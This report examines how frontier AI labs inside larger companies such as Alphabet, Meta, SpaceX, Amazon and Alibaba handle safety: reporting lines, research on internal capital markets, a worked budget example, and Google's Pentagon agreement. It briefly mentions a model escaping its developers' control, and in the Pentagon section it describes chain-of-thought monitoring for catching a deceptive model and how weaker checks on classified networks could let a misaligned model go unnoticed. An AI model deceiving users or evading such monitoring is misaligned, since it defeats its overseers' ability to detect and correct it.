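# Safety governance when a frontier AI developer is one division of a larger company

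## What does it mean for an AI lab to be one division of a larger company?

Several of the most capable AI models come from units inside much larger companies. Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models inside Alphabet, Google's parent company. Meta Superintelligence Labs is part of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and xAI, the developer of Grok, belongs to the rocket and satellite company SpaceX. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese online retailer Alibaba also have their own labs. In such companies, the people who make the final decisions about budgets, products and senior appointments are also responsible for businesses such as search advertising, rocket launches or online shopping. Some of their decisions affect how well the lab handles severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a damaging cyberattack or escaping its developers' control.

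### Companies and their parts

A parent is a company that owns and controls another business, and the parent together with everything it controls is the group. A unit inside a group can be legally either a division or a subsidiary. A division is part of a company and has no legal identity of its own. Its staff work for the company, its contracts are the company's, and the company's chief executive can overrule its head. A subsidiary is a separate legal company, with its own directors and accounts, in which the parent holds all or most of the shares. The distinction matters a good deal when someone sues, but less from day to day, because the parent chooses the subsidiary's directors and can replace them. In ordinary business speech, "division" often covers both.

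Google DeepMind shows that the forms can be hard to tell apart. DeepMind began as an independent British company, and Google bought it in 2014. In April 2023 Google combined it with Brain, an AI team from Google Research, to form what DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis called "a single, focused unit" (*Announcing Google DeepMind*, 2023). He also announced a Scientific Board for the unit, a committee of researchers that would oversee research progress and direction. It was very different from a board of directors, which has legal duties and can dismiss a chief executive.

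A conglomerate, or diversified firm, is a company that runs several different businesses under one board and top management. A frontier AI developer, or lab, is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models that are at or near the highest capability of their time.

The safety function is the staff, in any part of the company, whose job is to assess, reduce or check the risks of the models. Some test new models for dangerous abilities, others build safeguards, and others review the results.

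A frontier safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches them. The developer picks a capability that would be dangerous if misused, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and sets in advance the level that would count as a warning. It then tests new models for that capability. If a model reaches that level, the developer has committed to respond, for example by tightening security around the model, strengthening safeguards for users or delaying the release.

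The launch review is the internal decision on whether to release a model or a product built on it. A group may review the same model more than once, because after the lab clears it, a product team must still decide whether to put it into a search engine or a phone. A framework only works if someone with the power to stop a launch applies it, and in a group that person could work in the lab, in a product division or at head office.

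### The main cases in late 2026

The table lists six labs and their parent companies. A reporting line is the chain of managers who set a team's work, pay and budget. Voting control is the power to elect the parent's directors.

| Lab (parent) | Legal form | Head of the lab, and whom the head reports to | Parent's main source of revenue | Voting control of the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | Unit of Google, itself a subsidiary of Alphabet | Koray Kavukcuoglu, to Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet | Advertising | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with about 52% of votes |
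| Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta) | Division | Alexandr Wang, to Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive | Advertising | Zuckerberg, through shares with extra votes |
| xAI (SpaceX) | A separate company when SpaceX bought it in February 2026 | Elon Musk, who also runs the parent | Satellite internet and rocket launches | Musk |
| Microsoft AI (Microsoft) | Division | Mustafa Suleyman, to Satya Nadella, chief executive (as arranged in 2024) | Business software and cloud computing | No controlling holder |
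| AGI group (Amazon) | Division | Peter DeSantis, to Andy Jassy, chief executive | Retail by sales, cloud computing by profit | No controlling holder |
| Token Foundry, home of the Qwen models (Alibaba) | Division | Eddie Wu, the group's chief executive, leads it himself | Online shopping | No majority holder; a partnership of senior managers nominates most directors |

Reporting lines from the AI division to the top of the company are short at Google, Amazon and Alibaba. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis told Google staff that Kavukcuoglu would lead the lab and report to Pichai, while Hassabis became chair. Kavukcuoglu is responsible for frontier research, the development of Gemini and the Gemini app, so one person answers for both the research and a large consumer product. Jassy set out a similar arrangement in a memo that Amazon published in December 2025. DeSantis,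 a cloud executive with 27 years at the company, took charge of the team Amazon calls AGI (for artificial general intelligence), along with chip design and quantum computing, and reports directly to Jassy. At Alibaba, Wu leads the model division personally, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Chen (2026), *Alibaba forges Token Foundry as it hammers AI ambitions into shape*. Below Wu, Dayiheng Liu heads the Qwen language models, according to two employees cited in The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*. With short reporting lines, a warning about a dangerous model passes through few managers on its way to the top, as does a demand for an earlier launch on its way down.

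Microsoft is harder to fit into a single row. Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, joined in March 2024 to run consumer AI and reported directly to Nadella, according to 新浪网's *DeepMind联合创始人加盟微软* (2026), a Chinese portal's reprint of news from the time. He still held the title of chief executive of Microsoft AI in June 2026, according to Okemwa's *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks* (2026). By then Jacob Andreou had taken over the Copilot assistant, once part of Suleyman's job, according to Constantin's *The 33-year-old ex-Snap exec Nadella is trusting to fix Copilot* (2026). Ali Farhadi leads the team that builds Microsoft's own frontier models, and he told Foley, in *Microsoft 2.5* (2026), that the team's long-term mission was self-sufficiency. Finding out who at Microsoft could stop a model launch would therefore mean asking about at least four people.

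Parent companies also reorganize these units often. In June 2026, Alibaba merged two teams into Token Foundry. One of them, Future Life Lab, had until then been part of Taobao and Tmall Group, the shopping business, under an executive who was also chief technology officer of Alibaba's marketing arm.

Amazon changed course faster still. In June DeSantis admitted that its models "haven't been at the frontier" and said he hoped to close the gap within a year (Stan, 2026, *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*). By the end of July Amazon had closed a research site called the AGI Lab, stopped developing most of its Nova models and moved resources to a team under the researcher Pieter Abbeel (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*). The new model, Ergo, came out at the start of December, with 1.1 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training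 sets) and a license for customers to download and modify it. One analyst said it "doesn't leapfrog anyone" (Herrera, 2026, *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet*). The table therefore includes Amazon more for its ambitions and spending than for how its models rank.

The six parent companies differ more in who controls the votes than in legal form. Alphabet's Class B shares carry ten votes each, and PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a shareholder proposal on the site of an investors' network, puts the founders' combined vote at 52%. Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta by similar means, and Musk controls SpaceX. Outside shareholders who thought one of these three companies was careless about AI could complain, sell or sue, but they could not outvote the founders. At Microsoft and Amazon, a large enough coalition of investors could in principle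 replace the board.

The parent companies also differ in how diversified they are. Alphabet and SpaceX are fully diversified. Alphabet (2026) describes itself as "a collection of companies, the largest of which is Google", and its other businesses include driverless cars and drug discovery. The D&O Diary (2026), a blog on the liability of directors and officers, reported when SpaceX's merger closed that the company now combined rockets, satellites, AI infrastructure and data platforms. Meta is closer to a single business with a lab inside it. Nearly all its money comes from advertising on its own apps, and the lab's models go largely into those apps. Amazon and Alibaba combine retail with cloud computing, which have little in common, while Microsoft's businesses are closely related.

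Even Alphabet looks less diversified when judged by revenue instead of by the number of companies it owns, since advertising still pays for most of the rest. These differences limit how far findings about conglomerates apply to these companies. Studies of how a head office divides money among different kinds of businesses apply fairly well to Alphabet and SpaceX. At Meta, it matters more how much one business depends on the lab's success.

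### Labs without a parent

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of the GPT and Claude models, have no parent company. Their own executives and boards decide what to train and release, and no outside chief executive can move their safety staff to another department. But they depend heavily on other companies for money and for compute, the chips and data-centre capacity needed to train, test and run models. Microsoft has made large investments in OpenAI since 2019. *Peter DeSantis to lead Amazon’s Nova AI organization* (Gülen, 2025) describes Amazon's investments in Anthropic as massive. In December 2025, Amazon was also reportedly in talks over a $10 billion stake in OpenAI.

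Amazon is a supplier as well as an investor. Herrera wrote that for most of the period since ChatGPT appeared, Amazon's main value to the AI industry has been as a data-centre host for companies such as Anthropic. An investor or supplier of this size can set terms, ask for early access or decline to invest more, and a lab that needs chips next year has reason to listen. But it has only the rights that its contract and shares give it, whereas a parent company can give the lab instructions.

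Independence also puts financial pressure on a lab. A stand-alone lab has to keep persuading outsiders to fund it, and a model held back for safety reasons earns nothing in the meantime. A lab inside Alphabet or Meta can draw on its parent's advertising profits instead.

The two kinds of lab also have commercial ties. Amazon earns money when Anthropic's models run in its data centres, and Amazon now offers customers Ergo as well. A parent company may therefore have a stake in the success of its own lab's rivals, so it can't be assumed to back only its in-house model.

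### Four ways a parent can affect risk management

A parent company has four ways to influence how its lab manages severe risks: incentives, resources, use of the models across the group, and oversight by the parent's leadership. Each can make the lab safer or less safe.

Incentives are the rewards and pressures that reach the lab from the group's finances. Meta expects capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, nearly double the $72.2 billion it spent in 2025. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Wang recalled on a podcast how Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, had taken him aside many times to warn him that "this model has to work" and that failure would be very bad financially. This is good evidence of pressure on the head of a lab, but safety testing did not come up, so it doesn't show how the pressure affected testing. The advertising business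 that raises the stakes also gives Meta the money to withstand a model's delay, whereas a start-up might run out of cash. A company with billions of users also has a great deal to lose from a public disaster.

Resources are the money, staff and compute that the parent supplies. When Google formed Google DeepMind, Hassabis said one reason was to combine its researchers with the group's computing power and infrastructure. Alibaba trains its next Qwen model on chips from its own semiconductor subsidiary, T-Head, according to TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026). Safety work also needs these resources, because searching thoroughly for dangerous abilities requires running a model a very large number of times, and much research on safeguards involves training models. A rich parent can fund this work whether or not it earns anything. But it can also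 give the chips to paying customers or the next training run instead, and Amazon's treatment of the Nova models shows that a head office can withdraw support from work it was promoting only months earlier.

Other parts of the group also use the lab's models. Hassabis described his lab in 2026 as "the AI engine room of Google", and Gemini models supply the AI answers in Google Search and power an app with more than 950 million monthly users. At Amazon, the AGI team has overseen the Nova models and the software behind the Alexa voice assistant, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Names New AI Chief Amid Battle to Take on Tech Rivals* (2025). Every product benefits when the lab fixes a flaw before release, but a flaw it misses can reach hundreds of millions of people through products it did not design. Each product may also connect the model to data and tools that were absent from the lab's tests.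 Some of this use is internal deployment, in which the group's staff work with a model, sometimes one that the public never sees.

The parent's chief executive and board oversee the lab, and whoever holds the shareholder votes has power over them. Large companies have lawyers, auditors and security departments that a young lab may lack, and their directors can ask for a second opinion on a risky launch from people whose careers do not depend on it. But those directors also have many other businesses to watch. In his letter on the new leadership of Google DeepMind, Pichai discussed Search, YouTube, Cloud and robotics and told staff that they had to keep moving fast. He did not mention safety testing, though a letter about appointments would be unlikely to cover it. The D&O Diary argued that SpaceX's purchase of xAI had brought the lab's legal and regulatory exposure within the parent's own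 governance. On that view, AI can become a core operating risk for a company whose main concern used to be rockets, and the insurers who cover its directors have reason to ask for evidence that the board is monitoring that risk.

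## What does research on diversified firms predict?

Economists have long studied how a conglomerate's head office divides money among its businesses. They call this an internal capital market, because the businesses compete for a limited budget much as independent companies compete for investors. The same reasoning applies to any scarce input, including the chips that Google must divide among its products, its cloud customers and its lab. The research gives reasons to expect a head office to divide money better than outside investors would, as well as reasons to expect it to do worse.

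### Picking winners

*Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (Stein, 1997) makes the favourable case for diversified firms. Suppose a group has five worthwhile projects and enough money for three. Because head office controls all five, it has the right to take cash from one project and give it to another. A bank that has lent to one of the projects can only refuse it further credit. Head office can therefore rank the projects, fund the best three and move the money again when the ranking changes. Stein called this winner-picking, and wrote that "headquarters' job is to pick winners and losers in this competition" (quoted in Brusco and Panunzi, 2005). Winner-picking makes the group more valuable even if head office cannot raise any more money in total. Amazon's shift of resources away from its Nova models looks like an example of this.

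Stein argued that if chief executives spend too much on growth because they like running large companies, this should distort the size of the total budget more than how it is split among divisions. Once the total is fixed, an executive who wants a big empire also wants a valuable one, and so has reason to send money where it earns the most. The argument is weaker for pet projects, which give the chief executive unusual personal satisfaction. A frontier AI lab could be a pet project for a founder who cares a great deal about AI, and it would then receive more money than its returns justify.

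Stein's model also implies that head offices may choose projects better when they oversee a small and focused set. By that reasoning, Meta's management should be better placed to judge its lab's plans than SpaceX's, which has to compare AI training runs with rockets. *Why Firms Diversify* links the value of diversification to information-based assets such as research and development, which is another reason to expect a research lab to do well inside a group. Small, undiversified firms with such assets, like DeepMind in 2014, are also unusually likely to become targets in friendly mergers.

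### Lobbying and cross-subsidy

Scharfstein and Stein (2000), in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, try to explain why strong divisions so often seem to subsidise weak ones. A self-interested chief executive has no obvious reason to prefer weak divisions, so their model adds division managers who are also self-interested.

Each manager splits his time between running the division and improving his bargaining position. He might speak at conferences to attract job offers, or keep the division's accounts so opaque that no successor could easily take over. The manager of a weak division loses less by neglecting his work, because an hour of it produces little. He also has less to look forward to, because a weak division merits only a small budget. Managers of weak divisions therefore lobby more. Later the chief executive has to persuade the manager to stay, and Scharfstein and Stein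 write the condition for his staying as:

w + γθk(I) ≥ g(r)

Here w is the manager's cash wage and θk(I) is the division's output from an investment of I, where θ is the division's productivity and k grows ever more slowly as I rises. The manager enjoys a small fraction γ of that output as perks and status. On the other side, g(r) is the value of his best outside offer after he spends effort r on lobbying. The chief executive can satisfy him by raising either his wage or his budget.

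She tends to choose the budget. Any wage she pays comes out of money she could have spent on things she likes or reported as profit. If she moves investment from the strong division to the weak one, she bears only a small fraction of the loss and shareholders bear the rest. Shareholders would rather she paid cash, but they aren't part of the negotiation and can't set each division's budget.

The model predicts large distortions when one division is much stronger than the other and the chief executive has little personal stake in the value of the company. Neither manager lobbies if both divisions are strong. If both are weak, the chief executive pays both managers in cash, because taking money from one to placate the other achieves nothing. Between two middling divisions, each manager may lobby only because he expects the other to, which leaves both worse off.

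Rajan, Servaes and Zingales (2000), in *The Cost of Diversity*, made a similar prediction for a different reason. In their model, each of two divisions chooses between an investment that helps the whole company and one that mainly helps its own manager. NBER's *The Diversification Discount and Inefficient Investment* (1998), a summary of their working paper, illustrates this with Gucci handbags and perfume. Both lines gain if both protect the brand, but either could cut quality to raise its own profits at the company's expense. The temptation grows as the divisions' resources and prospects diverge. Head office has limited power over the managers, so it secures their cooperation by moving funds to the division with the poorer prospects. When the divisions are similar, head office moves funds towards the better opportunities, as in Stein's model.

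Data on American companies fit these accounts fairly well. Scharfstein and Stein cite work by Shin and Stulz, who found that a division's investment depended on the cash flow of unrelated divisions in the same firm, whether or not it had the best opportunities. *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II* (Scharfstein, 1998) found that stand-alone firms adjusted their investment to the prospects of their industries, while conglomerates' divisions hardly did. The problem was worse where top managers owned little of the company. Of the 165 conglomerates in Scharfstein's 1979 sample, only 53 were still independent and diversified by 1994. Another 55 had sold unrelated divisions to concentrate on one business, and the other 57 had disappeared, nearly all through takeovers.

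Chevalier objected that conglomerates' divisions may differ from stand-alone firms in ways the data do not show. Gertner, Powers and Scharfstein answered by comparing the same divisions before and after their parents spun them off, and found that investment tracked industry prospects much more closely afterwards. This comparison is a better test, though head offices choose which divisions to spin off and may choose ones that were about to change anyway.

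### Does diversification destroy value?

If head offices waste money, investors should pay less for a conglomerate than for its parts separately. To test this, researchers split each company into the business segments reported in its accounts, value each segment as if it were a typical single-business firm in the same industry, and compare the total with the company's market value. If the market value is lower, the difference is called the diversification discount.

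Lang and Stulz (*Tobin's q, Corporate Diversification, and Firm Performance*, 1994) found that diversified firms had a lower Tobin's q than comparable portfolios of specialised firms throughout the 1980s. Tobin's q is the ratio of a firm's market value to the cost of replacing its assets, and the yearly average gap ranged from 0.27 to 0.73 between 1978 and 1990. Berger and Ofek (*Diversification's Effect on Firm Value*, 1995) put the average loss at 13% to 15% of value in 1986–1991, and found a smaller loss where a firm's segments were in the same broad industry. They attributed part of the loss to overinvestment and cross-subsidy. Rajan and his co-authors found an average shortfall of 9.6% in 108,050 yearly observations of divisions from 1979 to 1993, although a number of conglomerates traded at a premium. Graham, Lemmon and Wolf (*Does Corporate Diversification Destroy Value?*) reported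 that, by the standard methods, diversified firms trading at a discount had together lost more than $800 billion of value in 1995.

But a discount does not prove that diversification caused the loss in value, because firms choose whether to diversify. Lang and Stulz found that firms that diversified were already performing poorly. Graham and his co-authors found that at least half the discount arose because diversifying companies bought businesses that were already cheap. Campa and Kedia (2002), in *Explaining the Diversification Discount*, used three statistical methods to correct for the characteristics that lead firms to diversify. The discount always shrank, and it sometimes became a premium. Their 2000 working paper, which used data from 1978 to 1996, also found signs of self-selection among firms that narrowed their business.

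In *Does Diversification Cause the "Diversification Discount"?*, Villalonga (2004) used 60,930 yearly observations of 8,937 firms and found an average discount of 12.3% for diversified firms when she valued segments by their assets. She then compared the change in value at 150 firms that had moved from one segment to several with the change at single-business firms that had looked about equally likely to diversify. She found no statistically significant effect with any of three methods, and concluded that diversification does not destroy value on average. However, all her corrected estimates were still negative, and a modest loss would be hard to detect with only 150 diversifying firms.

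Villalonga questioned the measurements too. Companies decide for themselves how to group their activities into segments, and many combine different businesses in one segment. *Diversification Discount or Premium?* (2004) measured diversification in two ways, using 12,708 yearly observations from 1989 to 1996. Company accounts showed an average of 1.7 segments per firm and a discount of 0.18 in Tobin's q. Census records of individual workplaces showed 7.9 business units per firm, and the same firms had a premium of 0.28. Villalonga gave two possible reasons for the difference. Census data pick up many closely related businesses, which may benefit from common ownership, and companies may define their segments in ways that make them look like poor performers. The premium nearly vanished when she looked only at manufacturers, so the result depends a good deal on which industries are in the sample.

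Hund, Monk and Tice repeated Villalonga's matching exercise with a much larger sample and found the discount nearly unchanged. They also argued for comparing whole diversified firms with specialised firms of similar sales and age, and on that comparison the diversified firms were worth more. Lamont and Polk (2002), in *Does diversification destroy value?*, tried to separate the effect of diversification from firms' choice to diversify. They held each firm's mix of businesses fixed and found that firm value fell when changes in the industries made its divisions less alike. Villalonga replied that this shows the cost of having very different divisions rather than the cost of having several.

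The average effect of diversification is positive or negative depending on the data and the comparison group, so it is a poor guide to any one company. The evidence more consistently supports the view that related businesses work better together than unrelated ones, and that wide differences between divisions cause problems. The finding about wide differences is more relevant to AI groups, since a fast-growing lab often sits beside a mature advertising or retail business. But this evidence comes mostly from outside the firm, and *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* acknowledges that researchers have little direct knowledge of how companies allocate capital internally.

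### Dividing 100 units between a mature business and a lab

A small example with illustrative numbers shows how these mechanisms interact with risks to the public. A head office divides 100 units of budget between a mature business and an AI lab. With a budget of I, the mature business earns 10√I and the lab earns 20√I, so the lab earns twice as much from the same budget, and in both divisions each extra unit earns less than the one before. The lab's projects also cause expected harm to outsiders equal to half of what the lab earns, and the group pays for none of it.

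A head office that maximises the group's return moves money between the mature business and the lab until the last unit of money earns the same in each. That happens when the mature business gets 20 and the lab gets 80, and the group then earns 223.6.

Lobbying can change these budgets. The head of the mature business enjoys perks worth 5% of his division's return and has an outside offer worth 3 units. With a budget of 20, his job is worth only 2.2 to him, so the chief executive must find another 0.8 to keep him. She could pay it in cash, or she could raise his budget to 36, at which point his division earns 60 and his 5% comes to 3. The bigger budget saves 0.8 in salary but lowers the group's return by 3.6, to 220. If she personally bears only 5% of that loss, the bigger budget costs her 0.2, compared with 0.8 for the salary. A sole owner would bear the whole loss, and so would raise the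 budget only to about 22 and pay the rest in cash.

If the group has to pay for the harm, half of the lab's earnings go to compensation. The lab is then no more profitable than the mature business, and the best split is 50 each.

The lab may also be able to make its projects safer. Suppose 10 units of safety testing, which earn nothing, cut the harm from half of the lab's return to a tenth of it. A head office that pays for harm would then give 21 units to the mature business and 79 to the lab, including the 10 for testing.

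| Case | Mature business | Lab | Group's return before paying for harm | Harm to outsiders | Return minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head office maximises the group's return | 20 | 80 | 223.6 | 89.4 | 134.2 |
| Head of the mature business lobbies | 36 | 64 | 220.0 | 80.0 | 140.0 |
| Group pays for harm, no testing available | 50 | 50 | 212.1 | 70.7 | 141.4 |
| Group pays for harm, testing available | 21 | 79, of which 10 on testing | 211.9 | 16.6 | 195.3 |

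Lobbying happens to help outsiders here because it moves money away from the lab, the unit that harms them. If the lab were the weaker division, lobbying would enlarge it and add to the harm.

In the case with testing, the lab's total budget is almost the same as when nobody pays for harm, at 79 units instead of 80, but the lab spends it differently. Testing and the small shift in budgets reduce the group's return by 11.7 units and the harm to outsiders by 72.8 units. A head office that cares only about the group's return would therefore not pay for the testing, however well it understood the lab, unless the group itself bore at least about 16% of the harm. The group could bear it through lost customers, damage to its other brands or court awards. Court awards depend on how far the law shields a parent company from its lab's liabilities.

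### Predictions for AI safety

These studies measured investment and market value, not safety. By those measures, a project that enriches shareholders while endangering the public counts as a success. Any prediction about safety at AI labs is therefore an inference from the models, and those inferences conflict.

The parent's other profits should let it tolerate delays when its lab holds back a model. They can also pay for compliance, including security staff and record-keeping that bring in no sales. The parent may have more reason to spend this money than a stand-alone lab would, because a scandal over an AI model could cost it advertisers or cloud customers who never used the model. This is similar to the Gucci example, where one product line can damage a brand that another depends on. Testing pays for itself sooner when the group bears a larger share of the harm in this way.

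Internal politics might even protect safety work. A safety function resembles a weak division because it has little measurable return. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, managers of weak divisions get more than would be efficient. A safety lead who is sought by rival labs and hard to replace could likewise bargain for staff and computing time, though finance researchers would count that as waste. The comparison is loose because the managers in the model run whole businesses, while a safety lead may have to bargain with the head of the lab rather than the chief executive.

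The same models also suggest how a parent could underfund safety work. A head office that is good at picking winners will cut whatever earns least, and testing that mostly protects third parties earns very little. If Shin and Stulz's finding carries over, a bad year in advertising or retail could shrink the lab's budget, including its testing budget, without making its AI models any less dangerous. Lobbying could also make the risks harder to see. A division manager who keeps his accounts opaque becomes hard to replace, and if a lab leader kept test results opaque, head office would be unable to judge a launch.

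A parent company's concern about financial risk could restrain its lab to some extent. In Dai, Giroud and colleagues' *A Q Theory of Internal Capital Markets*, head office considers each division's risk as well as its productivity, and it may spin off even a productive division to raise cash. A parent that feared large losses from its lab might therefore limit the lab's budget or spin the lab off. A spin-off would protect the parent's shareholders, but the lab could continue the same dangerous work under new owners.

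Scharfstein found less misallocation where top managers held larger stakes, which suggests that lobbying distorts budgets less at Meta, SpaceX and Alphabet, which their founders control, than at Microsoft or Amazon. The effect may be weaker than the founders' voting power implies, since shares with extra votes give them a larger share of the votes than of the company's value. A large stake also gives a founder a financial reason to prevent losses to the group, but not losses to anyone else. In the example above, a sole owner would refuse to overfund the mature business, but would have no more financial reason than a hired chief executive to pay for the testing.

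## How do the parent's commercial interests shape what the lab builds and releases?

Economic theory is consistent with two opposing claims. The first is that a parent wants its lab to earn money and help its other businesses, so it presses the lab to release models early and drop rules that hinder sales. The second is that a parent with large profits elsewhere and a reputation to protect can wait until a model is safe. The fullest evidence for the first claim is Google's dealings with the Pentagon, and the best evidence for the second is Meta's delay of an AI agent called Muse.

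### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against it, and Google let the contract expire, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. That year Google also published AI principles listing applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Alex Turner, who spent more than two years on Google DeepMind's safety team, credits the principles with Google's decision that year to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract (*Why I left Google DeepMind*, 2026).

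Google deleted the list in February 2025. In the new text, it promised "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of the lab, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, presented the new principles in a blog post. They wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments with shared values should work together, according to Fortune (2025). The post did not mention the deleted promises, and the Office of Senator Markey called the post's language vague in a letter to Google.

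Hassabis put his name to the change, so the parent did not simply overrule its lab, but the change made commercial pressure harder to resist. A fixed prohibition rules out a contract before any customer offers one. According to Turner, Google's test is now apparently whether the benefits "substantially outweigh the harms". Staff have to apply that test when a customer has already offered a contract and the sales division wants to sign it.

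### The Pentagon agreement

On 27 April 2026, Google employees published a letter asking Sundar Pichai to refuse a deal for classified military use of Gemini. More than 580 people signed, including over 20 directors and vice presidents. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) put the number above 600 and noted that Google was still negotiating. News of a signed deal broke the next day. According to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, The Information learned the terms from one person familiar with the matter. A Google representative later confirmed the deal.

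Google's agreement gives the Pentagon access to Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". It reportedly says the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts said this wording does not bind the Pentagon (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). The government can also ask Google to adjust the model's safety settings. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, read the terms as obliging Google to remove any safeguard that blocks a lawful use. Google can't see what anyone asks the model to do, because classified networks have no outside connection.

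That last point matters for severe risks as well as for military ethics. One of the better ways to catch a model deceiving its users is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Turner argued that a classified data centre would not by default have people trained to do this, so a misaligned model would face weaker checks there than in Google's own systems. He was partly guessing how Google had set up the service, and he hoped the military would develop the expertise itself.

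Google defended the agreement in a statement, saying it was proud to join other AI and cloud companies in supporting national security (Washington Examiner, *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). Kent Walker, president of global affairs at the parent company, Alphabet, answered staff in a memo. He wrote that staying engaged with governments would help democracies benefit from responsible technology, according to a Financial Times report relayed in techyes' *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*.

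Turner had tried to get better terms. He wrote a 25-page proposal that included contract language and called for a review body to advise on sensitive contracts. Google Cloud, the division that sells computing services to governments, would have had two of the body's seven seats, and the body could have delayed a deal by at most ten days. Google could have overruled it, but would have had to tell its AI staff in a yearly report. Hassabis asked two senior policy staff to evaluate the proposal. Turner says he never received an assessment, and Google signed a few weeks later. He resigned in June. His account of these exchanges is one-sided, and he accepts that there may have been a legitimate complication he didn't know about.

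Before the signing, Turner had also sent colleagues a memo predicting that Google would give in. His reasons included Google's many government contracts and its exposure to American monopoly cases. If he was right, the lab's position inside Google made refusal riskier, because an angry government could retaliate against businesses unrelated to Gemini. No published record shows that Pichai weighed this risk in his decision.

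Google has also turned down military work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice controls for swarms of autonomous drones, although it had advanced in the competition. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but The Next Web reports that Bloomberg saw records showing the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. So some part of the company could still stop a project on ethical grounds, at least when the product was plainly a weapon and the sum was small for Google.

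### Would an independent lab have refused?

OpenAI, which has no parent, signed a similar deal, as did xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic, which also has no parent, refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. All four labs with parents therefore accepted, as did one of the two without. This is only weak evidence that having a parent makes a lab more likely to accept, because if one of the six had been chosen at random to refuse, there would have been a one-in-three chance of choosing a lab without a parent.

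OpenAI and Google differed more in the terms they accepted than in their decisions to work with the Pentagon. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, whereas Google agreed to adjust its settings on request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, told Nolan that Google's agreement looked "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. However, only part of OpenAI's contract is public, and Bullock warned that other clauses might undo its assurances.

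The public reaction gives some reason to doubt that a parent's reputation makes its lab careful. Google has far more customers to offend than OpenAI does, but its agreement attracted less attention. OpenAI faced a boycott of ChatGPT and lost at least one senior employee, after which its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. One possible reason is that people who dislike a decision about AI can easily give up a chatbot but would find it much harder to give up Search, Android and Gmail, so a large group may be harder to punish even if it has more reputation to lose.

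Google also stands to gain if Anthropic, the company that refused, succeeds. It is investing up to $40 billion in Anthropic, according to The Next Web, but did not adopt Anthropic's restrictions for its own models.

### Staff as a check on the parent

The 2018 protest worked, but staff at Google now have less bargaining power. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened it, and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists that staff had used to organise. The protest still had some effect in 2026. Turner's essay quotes a New York Times report that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had backed out before.

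In May 2026 a group of Google DeepMind employees in London began seeking union recognition. They had been angry since the weapons pledge was deleted, and the Pentagon agreement finally prompted them to act, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). They also objected to Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract that Google and Amazon signed with the Israeli government in 2021. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Britain's conciliation service.

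On 12 November two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, for a ballot covering about 1,000 staff in product-focused roles. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), relaying a WIRED report, quotes a union officer who said management had treated the talks as a "box-ticking exercise". A spokesperson for the lab replied that it respected employees' right to choose and had "acted in good faith from the outset". By December the organisers expected a vote soon. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), two anonymous organisers said they wanted the right to refuse certain projects for ethical reasons.

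Such a right would be harder to remove than the 2018 principles, because Google would have to negotiate with the union instead of making the change on its own. But it would not stop Google from selling a model that staff had already finished. This is a large gap for a general-purpose model, since the work that makes Gemini better for office users also makes it better for the Pentagon.

### Late safety documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro

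Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025 but didn't publish its model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests, until mid-April. Google explained the delay by calling the March version experimental. Outside researchers found that the card's first version lacked detail. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google and other developers had promised to be open about how they assess severe risks. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking that promise, and Google replied that it was meeting its commitments.

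Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a release. People outside the company can misuse any model they can use, so labeling a model "experimental" is a poor reason for Google to publish its safety information later. But late publication does not prove that Google tested the model late. The problem was also not limited to labs owned by larger companies. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

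### What anonymous engineers say about Search

The parent's main business may also influence which abilities a lab works on. One anonymous Google DeepMind engineer told Nolan that in the summer of 2025 Google neglected coding because it was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. A Google spokesperson acknowledged that the company needed to improve in coding and in agentic work, where a model carries out long tasks by itself, but the engineer is the only source for the explanation.

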